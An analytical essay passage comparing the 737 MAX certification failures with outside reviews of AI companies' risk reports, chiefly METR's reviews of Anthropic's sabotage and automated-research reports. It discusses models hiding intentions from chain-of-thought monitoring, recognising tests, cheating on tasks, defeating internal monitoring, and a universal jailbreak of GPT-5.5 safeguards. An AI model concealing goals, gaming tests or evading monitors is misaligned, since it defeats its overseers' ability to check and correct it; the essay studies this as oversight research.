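The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval in 2012 and got it in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the crashes killed 346 people.

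The FAA then invited officials from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in examining how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The FAA members of the panel had not worked on certifying the MAX. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Much of the panel's work concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally wanted it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules. During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft's handling was also unacceptable near a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel's chair, Christopher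 Hart, said this changed MCAS from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down during normal flight. The FAA (2021) later reviewed the aircraft and listed the reliance on one sensor as a safety issue, along with the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands. Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS in each crash, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

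### What the FAA knew about it

The panel found that the certification plans and some of the safety analyses were out of date and didn't describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Because the MAX was officially a modified version of an older aircraft, Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of old ones, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. An official would have had to piece together what the software did, what information it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel judged that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned these things from the documents.

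The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong with the flight controls, and it arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS. Important assumptions stayed in internal Boeing papers. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need didn't fully know about the system.

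Boeing may have told some FAA staff more in person. The panel couldn't see what those briefings contained, so someone at the agency may have understood how MCAS had changed. But the panel found that the agency as a whole knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Roll Call summarises this as a failure by Boeing to brief regulators adequately. The panel also held the FAA partly responsible. It thought the FAA should refuse descriptions that companies scatter across several documents, and it could not work out how anyone chose which items to show the agency's staff.

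### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law lets the FAA authorise a company's employees to approve parts of the company's own aircraft on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 people in Boeing's unit. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work.

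The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX and delegated more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, but later delegated those too. The people who ultimately decided whether those documents were acceptable worked for Boeing, which had written them, so they were not outside reviewers by the definition used here.

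The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought delegation could be safe with adequate supervision. Most aviation authorities delegate, because company engineers know the aircraft far better than a regulator could. Hart wrote in his covering letter that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. He gave the FAA's certification process much of the credit.

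In principle, delegation could help with an outdated document, since an engineer at Boeing was more likely than one at the FAA to know that MCAS had changed. But that engineer also had to be willing and able to raise the problem. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA's office had already found evidence of such pressure in interviews and asked Boeing to correct it. Employees with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit first. They could contact the FAA directly about narrow technical questions, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

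The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, because experienced reviewers tend to question a single sensor with no cross-check. But the FAA would have needed to do more than review the MCAS documents itself, because its engineers would have read the same incomplete descriptions.

### Four seconds

Some of the MAX's problems were visible in its approval documents to a reader with the right expertise. Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance on test flights allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and Boeing used this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to handle. After eight seconds, the stabiliser would have moved more than two degrees.

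Unlike test pilots, airline pilots don't know in advance which fault is coming and what to do about it, and they may have several alarms going off at once. The panel could find no study that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second figure went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events they were expecting. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, the obvious people to challenge the assumption.

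The safety calculations contained another questionable step. Boeing had to show that a hazardous failure of MCAS had a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. The system itself then needed a failure probability of no more than one in ten thousand. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation. Because the result met the target, only a reader who knew where the factor came from could have objected to it.

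Boeing and the FAA followed the rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft. The panel objected that the rule lets a company assess each change and the parts it affects without examining how everything works together. As Hart pointed out, rules can't cover every way complicated systems interact, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

### Unread, misunderstood or out of date

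Reviewers missed the faults for three reasons. QinetiQ did not read the Nimrod reports, and officials probably did not read much of the Gulf plans. The FAA lacked the expertise to challenge the reaction times for the MAX. The documents describing MCAS no longer matched the software Boeing was installing.

These causes need different remedies:

| Why the fault got through | Would more time help? | Would a second reviewer help? |
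|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the relevant part | Yes, if lack of time was the reason | Yes, if the second reviewer reads it |
| The reader lacked the expertise | Not much | Only if the second reviewer has it |
| The document no longer described the system | Only if the reviewer spends it looking at the system | Not if both reviewers rely on the same document |

Extra reviewers help when each has a fair chance of noticing the fault. But if the document omits the change that makes a system dangerous, each reviewer may have almost no chance of finding it, and adding more barely helps. A back-check that only rereads the document has the same weakness. Two careful readers could agree that MCAS was harmless because both were reading about the earlier version. To catch such an omission, somebody has to compare the document with the system or make the author report every significant change.

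Unread documents are the easiest of the three problems to detect. A manager could ask a reviewer what the plan says about blowouts, or insert an obvious error, such as walruses in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico, and see whether the reviewer reports it. Missing expertise is harder to detect from outside, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the document can still write pages of comments. The best sign of expertise is probably whether anyone asked for the evidence behind the main assumptions.

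The causes also overlap. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft often described the aircraft as designed and ignored decades of wear. Such safety cases were already out of date when they were written. Parts of the Gulf plans were accurate, but for a different place.

Sometimes it isn't clear which cause was responsible. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with the food-safety plan of a butcher at the centre of a food-poisoning outbreak. The plan listed a physically impossible cooling speed for meat, and the inspectors who visited the butcher missed it. They may have skipped that page, or read it without realising the speed was impossible.

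Who is to blame also depends on what went wrong. A reviewer who signs a report without reading it is at fault, whatever the author did. If the reviewer lacks the expertise, whoever gave them the job bears much of the blame. When a document is out of date, its author is mainly responsible, though a regulator that accepts scattered and incomplete descriptions makes it easier to leave documents out of date.

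### The documents that nobody investigated

Investigators studied all three documents closely because disasters had occurred, so the documents are a poor guide to how often reviewers fail. Investigators rarely study a faulty safety case for an aircraft that retired without an accident, or a reviewer who found a fault in time.

Suppose 60% of safety cases contain hazards that nobody has properly examined, and that this has no effect on the number of accidents. About six in ten accident inquiries would still find such hazards, and the investigators would probably treat them as a cause. To find out whether cursory review makes accidents more likely, researchers would also have to examine the safety cases of systems that didn't fail.

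Four other companies had Gulf plans nearly identical to BP's, and most of those plans also mentioned walruses, but none of the four had a blowout like BP's. The quality of the plan therefore doesn't explain why the accident happened to BP. The regulator approved almost the same document several times, which suggests that its failure was routine. Without the blowout, probably nobody outside the industry would have noticed the failure.

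Aviation's good safety record doesn't prove that review is careful, because manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid crashes, and pilots and mechanics catch many problems that a regulator misses. The record does show that judging the whole certification process by the 737 MAX would be a mistake.

Haddon-Cave also had the benefit of hindsight, so he knew to look for H73. Before the fire, it was one of many open hazards, and a conscientious reader would have had to follow up all of them without knowing which one would kill people. A thread on an aviation forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, includes a copy of a BBC report on the inquest. In it George Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, says that they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but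 he may well have been right about his colleagues' state of mind.

One way to allow for hindsight is to describe the fault without mentioning the accident and see whether it is still serious. In 2004, it would already have been a serious criticism to say that the adviser had signed off reports it had not read, or that 40% of the hazards were still open. The dead professor, the missing blowout section and the failure to update the description of MCAS are also serious faults without reference to the accidents.

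Other criticisms are less certain. Calling H73 "tolerable" looks indefensible now, but a fair judgment would require knowing how the team rated similar hazards that never caused a fire. It is also easier to imagine pilots struggling against MCAS after two crews have done so. The criticism of the four-second reaction time is clearer, because the NASA study that contradicted that assumption appeared in 2013, four years before the FAA certified the aircraft.

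## What have outsiders found in AI companies' safety documents?

A few AI companies have let outsiders examine their safety documents without waiting for an accident, whereas investigators studied the Nimrod, Gulf and 737 MAX documents closely only after people had died. The most detailed published reviews come from METR, which released five on Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it has often found Anthropic's argument weaker than the company claimed.

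### A checklist and one interview

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in the summer of 2025, about two models that customers were already using, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company describes the report as practice for requirements that its own policy might later impose. It covers sabotage, which here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, for aims its developer didn't intend, and that later contribute to a catastrophe.

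According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model tampering with safety research or with the training data for later models. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not dependably hide what it was doing on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

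Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft on 20 August 2025, about ten weeks before METR published its review. It also shared a draft review by its own internal critics and samples of data from its tests. METR then asked for information that these documents didn't contain. It listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, with an explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.

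The answers remain confidential, but METR asked Anthropic to show them to its employees so that anyone who knew of an error could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could approach other staff privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

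One interview is very little evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, an interview with one of them chosen at random would miss it 80% of the time. Ten interviews would have reduced that to 11%. METR therefore relied mostly on Anthropic's honesty and care in filling in the checklist. The checklist was still useful, because a company can excuse an omission more easily than a false answer to a precise question.

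### The answer that changed

Several items on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Staff and monitoring software check this text for signs of misbehaviour, which only works if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to leave it out of the text and still misbehave.

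Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

This error came to light because METR asked a question specific enough that someone at Anthropic had to check. Careful reading could not have exposed it, because the company itself had the facts wrong, and METR didn't have to inspect the training process. This is close to the best evidence of a substantive review that an outsider could hope for. The immediate change was to the report rather than to the models, although METR noted with approval that Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce such pressure in future models.

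In this episode, METR depended on Anthropic to find and hand over the evidence against Anthropic's own answer. METR also could not directly verify the estimates it received of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

### From 23 objections to 12

METR graded its objections by how much they mattered to Anthropic's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion, a significant issue cast real doubt on one of the claims behind it, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and neither METR nor Anthropic reported any critical issue in that version.

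The drop from 23 issues to 12 doesn't mean that Anthropic resolved exactly 11. Some issues in the final version were new, and METR had raised others in conversation without ever putting them in a draft. If three of the final 12 were new, for example, then 14 of the original 23 had been removed. The totals also don't show whether Anthropic removed an objection by supplying new evidence, explaining itself better or making a more modest claim.

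The first of the three remaining significant issues was about concealment. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad intentions would have to plan how to hide them, and that it was unlikely to succeed without writing the plan down. METR thought hiding them might not take any planning, because training could make the model habitually leave certain thoughts out of what it writes, much as a person can be tactful without planning to be.

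METR's second objection was that a model might behave well because it recognised a test, without writing anything about it. The test results, on which Anthropic's argument relied heavily, would then be too reassuring. The third objection was that Anthropic had rated some kinds of sabotage as too complicated for Opus 4 but had not explained how it judged this for tampering with safety research or training data. The difficulty would depend on the company's precautions. METR thought that without any, even current models might conceivably manage such tampering.

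METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The second reason is sound, but it won't hold once models are more capable, so a company that relies on it needs a better argument ready before then.

One of METR's minor objections is familiar from the experiments on journal reviewers. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden flaw and asked auditors to find it, which they did. METR replied that the flaw produced behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger that finding it was unsurprising. The result was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something rarer or subtler.

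METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear which pieces of evidence mattered most. That omission made the document harder to review well, because a reviewer with limited time would want to start with the evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

### The same verdict on a weaker argument

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received one version on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March, and it published a separate review of each in March. METR recommends reading its review of the February version because that is the version Anthropic originally submitted. This is good practice for reviewers, because someone who sees only the corrected report and its review will overestimate how well the company does without help.

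METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had rated each of Anthropic's main claims in much the same way as in 2025, so it is possible to compare the two reports by counting the ratings:

| METR's ratings | October 2025 (Opus 4 and 4.1) | March 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
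| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Significant issue with the reasoning | 3 | 7 |
| Significant issue with the information provided | 3 | 0 |

Anthropic had become better at providing information, but METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind nearly half of Anthropic's claims. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic's task had become harder, since a company can't rely as much on a model's incompetence once the model is more competent. Anthropic may instead have argued less carefully, and METR's reviewers may also have become stricter with practice.

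The "uncertain" rating went to an important claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR again worried that the model could tell when it was being tested. It also pointed to examples of mild misbehaviour, including cheating on tasks, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. None was serious in itself, but the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour too.

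METR's other main objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees. It made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and had not tried very hard to draw out the model's ability to conceal its reasoning.

METR also found an assumption that Anthropic had not stated. One of the eight dangers in the report was that Claude might sabotage research at another large AI developer. Anthropic's case that this was unlikely would be much weaker if such a developer began using Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards. METR wanted Anthropic to list this among the assumptions readers should watch.

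Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which then dropped or softened some of its objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic explained that it had done a basic human check of those tasks and that they looked no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Some of these explanations do not appear in the report, so other readers have to trust METR's judgment that they were good.

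In another private exchange, Anthropic told METR about faults in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring. But METR also, rightly, became slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had unnoticed faults.

### Weeks without an incident

By the time METR finished its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if major incidents or startling new abilities had emerged in that time.

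A few weeks without incident is decent evidence that a model doesn't misbehave seriously every day, or that it lacks a remarkable skill users would quickly discover, but it is poor evidence about rare catastrophes. Even a model with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, with the risk constant throughout, would have a 92% chance of causing none in its first six weeks. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had a longer record to rely on, because the aircraft had been flying for years.

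Anthropic had already released the model by the time of METR's review, so no finding could have stopped the release. METR could still have persuaded the company to withdraw the model, restrict it or treat the next one differently. That possibility is enough to meet the definition of a substantive review, because continuing to offer a model is also a decision. But withdrawing a model from paying customers is more expensive and embarrassing than delaying its release, so a reviewer probably needs stronger evidence to change a company's decision after release than before it.

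### What a staff survey can establish

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR mainly criticized the survey of Anthropic's employees about the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

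The number of respondents matters because a small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and all 16 say no. Even if one in ten of the company's staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time. The employees who would have said yes might also be the ones who had worked out how to get the most from the model, so their opinion could deserve more weight than the others'.

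Coarse answer options cause a different problem. Suppose the survey question is how likely the model is to finish a difficult project alone, and the lowest option is "below 50%". An employee who thinks the chance is 2% and one who thinks it is 45% will both choose that option. If staff estimates rose from 2% to 45% over six months, a survey meant to give early warning would show no change, even with a larger sample.

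METR also found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's summary of the results, which counted one person who had not answered a question as having answered no. In the invented survey, replacing 16 noes with 15 noes and a blank would barely affect the statistics. But people sometimes skip a question because they are unsure, and the miscount made the result look more reassuring than it was. Readers could hardly have discovered this from the summary alone, but an outside reviewer can find such errors by comparing a document with the records behind it.

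METR objected to the argument as a whole, and a better survey would not have resolved that objection. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before then. If a model did 80% of the work on a project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take about a fifth of the time. The model would still be unable to do the project alone, so a test for full automation would not detect the speedup.

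METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite all this. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

A statement that METR agreed the risk was very low would be true but misleading, because METR reached that view largely without the help of the document it was reviewing. Most reviewers have no test results of their own and would have had to either reject a correct conclusion or accept an unsupported one. Frances Kelsey faced a similar choice over thalidomide and insisted that the company supply the evidence.

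METR had no power to block a release, so it could separate its opinion of the model from its opinion of the report. It also published both an original and an updated review of this report because it expected Anthropic to make corrections.

### Testing the safeguards instead of the description

Anthropic's sabotage reports depend partly on systems that monitor how AI models behave inside the company. A reviewer can ask how accurate this monitoring is, as METR did in 2025, or try to defeat it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR published that test in March 2026. In October it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out and also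 found a number of new weaknesses.

Such a test is meant to find weaknesses, and experts given three weeks would find some in almost any security system. The findings show that reviewing a document is a poor substitute for testing the system it describes, though they don't show that the companies' conclusions about risk were wrong. The FAA's engineers could have read Boeing's description of MCAS many times without learning how the software had changed.

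### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misaligned models runs to about 60 pages. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm, that severe, pervasive misbehaviour it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining damage. It listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR had raised that objection in both of its earlier reviews of sabotage risk.

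METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and said they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR as doubting the methods but agreeing that the risk was low.

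A reviewer who sees only the report can find a gap in the reasoning but would probably miss an error like the one about training pressure in 2025. An outsider who knew only that METR had reviewed both reports might assume it had reviewed them in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues deserve credit for stating the difference clearly at the top of the page.

METR looked much more closely at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

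In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it was plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

This disagreement mattered more than most of the earlier ones. A company can answer a complaint about its reasoning by rewriting a paragraph, but a threshold is supposed to determine when the company starts treating its models as more dangerous, so being wrong about it could mean taking precautions too late. However, METR's cautious word "plausible" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic was right.

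### Evidence that only the reviewer has seen

Readers can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

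Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help competitors speed up theirs, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

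That argument is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic commercially. The secrecy is a serious drawback here because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could have trusted any competent reviewer to report clear evidence, but a second reviewer might have reached a different verdict on evidence this ambiguous. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also called for far more and better concrete evidence. A back-check, in which another organisation examines the same confidential material and publishes only whether it agrees, would solve part of the problem without giving anything to competitors.

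METR's disagreement had no obvious effect on Anthropic's next decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz criticises the company for releasing a new model a few days later without declaring the research threshold crossed. He says METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. He doesn't see how Anthropic could be confident after reading that estimate.

His criticism has some force, but METR's estimate referred to a different internal model. Mowshowitz thinks that model and the released one are reasonably close in ability. He may be right, but Anthropic could dispute it. A few days is also a short time to change a formal assessment. McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic's response to METR's objection in that analysis will be better evidence of the review's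 influence than the timing of one release.

### Reviews without the company's help

Outsiders can also review a published document without asking the company for anything else. In April 2026, outside researchers who had little contact with Google DeepMind reviewed one of its safety cases. They analyzed the risks themselves, searched for objections to the case and considered possible replies.

Doing a separate risk analysis is a sensible precaution because reviewers who begin with the author's list of dangers tend to check each item and may never ask what the list omits. An official who had first written down what could go wrong at a deepwater well would have been more likely to notice that BP's plan contained nothing about blowouts. Considering the author's replies also matters, because reviewers who can't ask questions may report a fault that the author could have cleared up in a sentence.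 Such replies reduced several of METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report.

One defence of the Google DeepMind safety case is that the company may have written it as research and not used it to decide whether to release a model. If so, a flaw in the case doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision, but it would still matter to anyone who planned to copy the argument. It would also be unclear what the company based its decision on.

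Scorecards cover many more companies in much less depth. The research organisation SaferAI, for example, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an index that grades companies on safety, with a new edition in summer 2026. Neither project needs a company's permission, so a company can't avoid a bad grade by refusing to take part.

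Applying the same criteria to every company makes omissions easy to see. If 11 companies name the person responsible for stopping a dangerous release and one doesn't, a reviewer comparing all 12 will notice, but someone reading only that company's framework might not. Long lists of criteria also leave less room for a reviewer's general impression of a company to influence the assessment.

But graders who score published frameworks can assess only what companies promise. They can judge whether a framework is complete and, to some extent, sound, but not whether the company follows it. Scoring a published framework would not have revealed that Anthropic had given the wrong answer about training pressure or had miscounted its survey. Companies can also raise their scores by adding the paragraphs that graders look for, which does no harm but is useful only if those paragraphs commit the company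 to something.

Total scores can also mislead. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5% of the score. A framework that said nothing about when to halt development could lose only that much and still outrank a shorter one that covered the question well. A reader concerned about a particular danger will therefore learn more from the marks for the relevant criteria than from the ranking.

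Scorecards and reviews with inside access are therefore poor substitutes for each other. A regulator with a small budget could use low scores to choose which companies to review from the inside, but a high score wouldn't justify skipping a company.

### A few willing companies

All five of METR's reviews of risk reports concern one company, but a few others have allowed some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents at work inside AI developers. Only four of the dozen or more companies with safety frameworks took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

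Companies that volunteer for review are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that six of 12 companies have a serious fault in their safety documents. Each of these six has a 10% chance of inviting reviewers, because it suspects they would find the fault, and each of the others has a 50% chance. On average, 3.6 companies would volunteer, and 17% of the volunteers would have a serious fault, compared with 64% of the companies that did not volunteer. A reviewer who judged the industry by the volunteers would greatly underestimate how common serious faults are, even if every review were perfect.

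The faults METR found are more likely to apply to other companies than its favourable verdicts are. Anthropic knew METR would read its reports, yet they still contained a wrong answer about training, a miscounted survey and several conclusions that went further than the evidence supported. Companies that expect no such reader probably make at least as many mistakes of this kind. Fewer of their mistakes may be visible, however, because a company that publishes only a few vague pages gives critics little to check. Anthropic's longer list of known faults should therefore not be taken as a sign that it is less careful.

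METR has also looked at more of the danger than the number of companies suggests, because the most serious risks probably come from the most capable models, and the four companies in the trial assessment include several leading developers. A thorough review of one leading company could matter more than a dozen reviews of companies whose models are years behind.

Companies may not remain willing to invite outside reviewers. METR has so far concluded each time that the risk was low, so Anthropic has never had to publish a review calling one of its models too dangerous to use. Inviting a critic is easier when both sides expect a mild verdict. As models become more capable, an unfavourable review could make a company give up a profitable release, and a company that chooses its own reviewer could then pick a more lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did.

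## On what terms do AI companies let outsiders review them?

A company that invites outside reviewers usually decides what they can see, whom they can talk to, how long they have and what they can publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a contract tends to settle these terms before the review begins, and that the public rarely sees the contract. The terms limit how substantive a review can be, because a skilled reviewer with four days and no access to staff will miss things that an average reviewer would find in three months.

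### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. It divides reviewers' access into what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

A reviewer with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the reviewer train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the reviewer examine and change all the internals.

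If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a reviewer with black-box access would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A reviewer who can read the model's output probabilities could calculate the answer's likelihood almost immediately, but would have to know which answer to look for. Further training can also reveal abilities that the model doesn't normally show, for example because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests.

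The information companies give reviewers about the model varies just as much. A company can describe its own safety tests in full or only answer yes or no to a question about them. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was useful, but METR could have learned much more from the results themselves.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels:

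| Level | Access to the model | Information, using training data as an example | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Which topics the company left out | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | How much of the data concerns topics with dangerous uses | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | A detailed breakdown, with some ability to search the data | An even larger gain, or a release that depends on the results |

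Companies worry that reviewers with more access can leak more information, and that those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and records of who opened what. A company can also let a reviewer study a model's internals while keeping the model on its own servers.

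These access levels mostly describe how closely a reviewer can examine a model, so even a reviewer with the deepest access might not know whether the company follows its own safety framework.

### Four days with Astra

Under the European Commission's code, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside tests of a model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. They add that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and so often find only the obvious problems.

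The terms had not improved much by September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit and then got only four days. An official at another research group told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Reviewers accept such terms partly because they may get no access at all if they refuse.

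Longer tests also have a drawback, because the company may change the model during the test and leave the reviewer assessing a version customers will never use. A short test has the same problem if the company changes the model afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around such safeguards for a wide range of requests.

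The institute had found a serious fault in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. OpenAI may well have been right, but the institute could not verify the final version, so the public had to take the company's word for it. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, whose documents described an earlier version of MCAS. A right to test again after the changes would have helped the institute more than an extra week of testing at the start.

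### How much to take on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

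AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

The two scales measure different things. A reviewer could have white-box access to a model but still rely on the company's word about where else it uses that model. Assurance levels are probably more useful to the public, because readers can use them to see which of the company's statements they still have to take on trust. Some of the paper's dozens of authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the paper's recommendations carefully, although the levels could also expose shallow work by those organisations.

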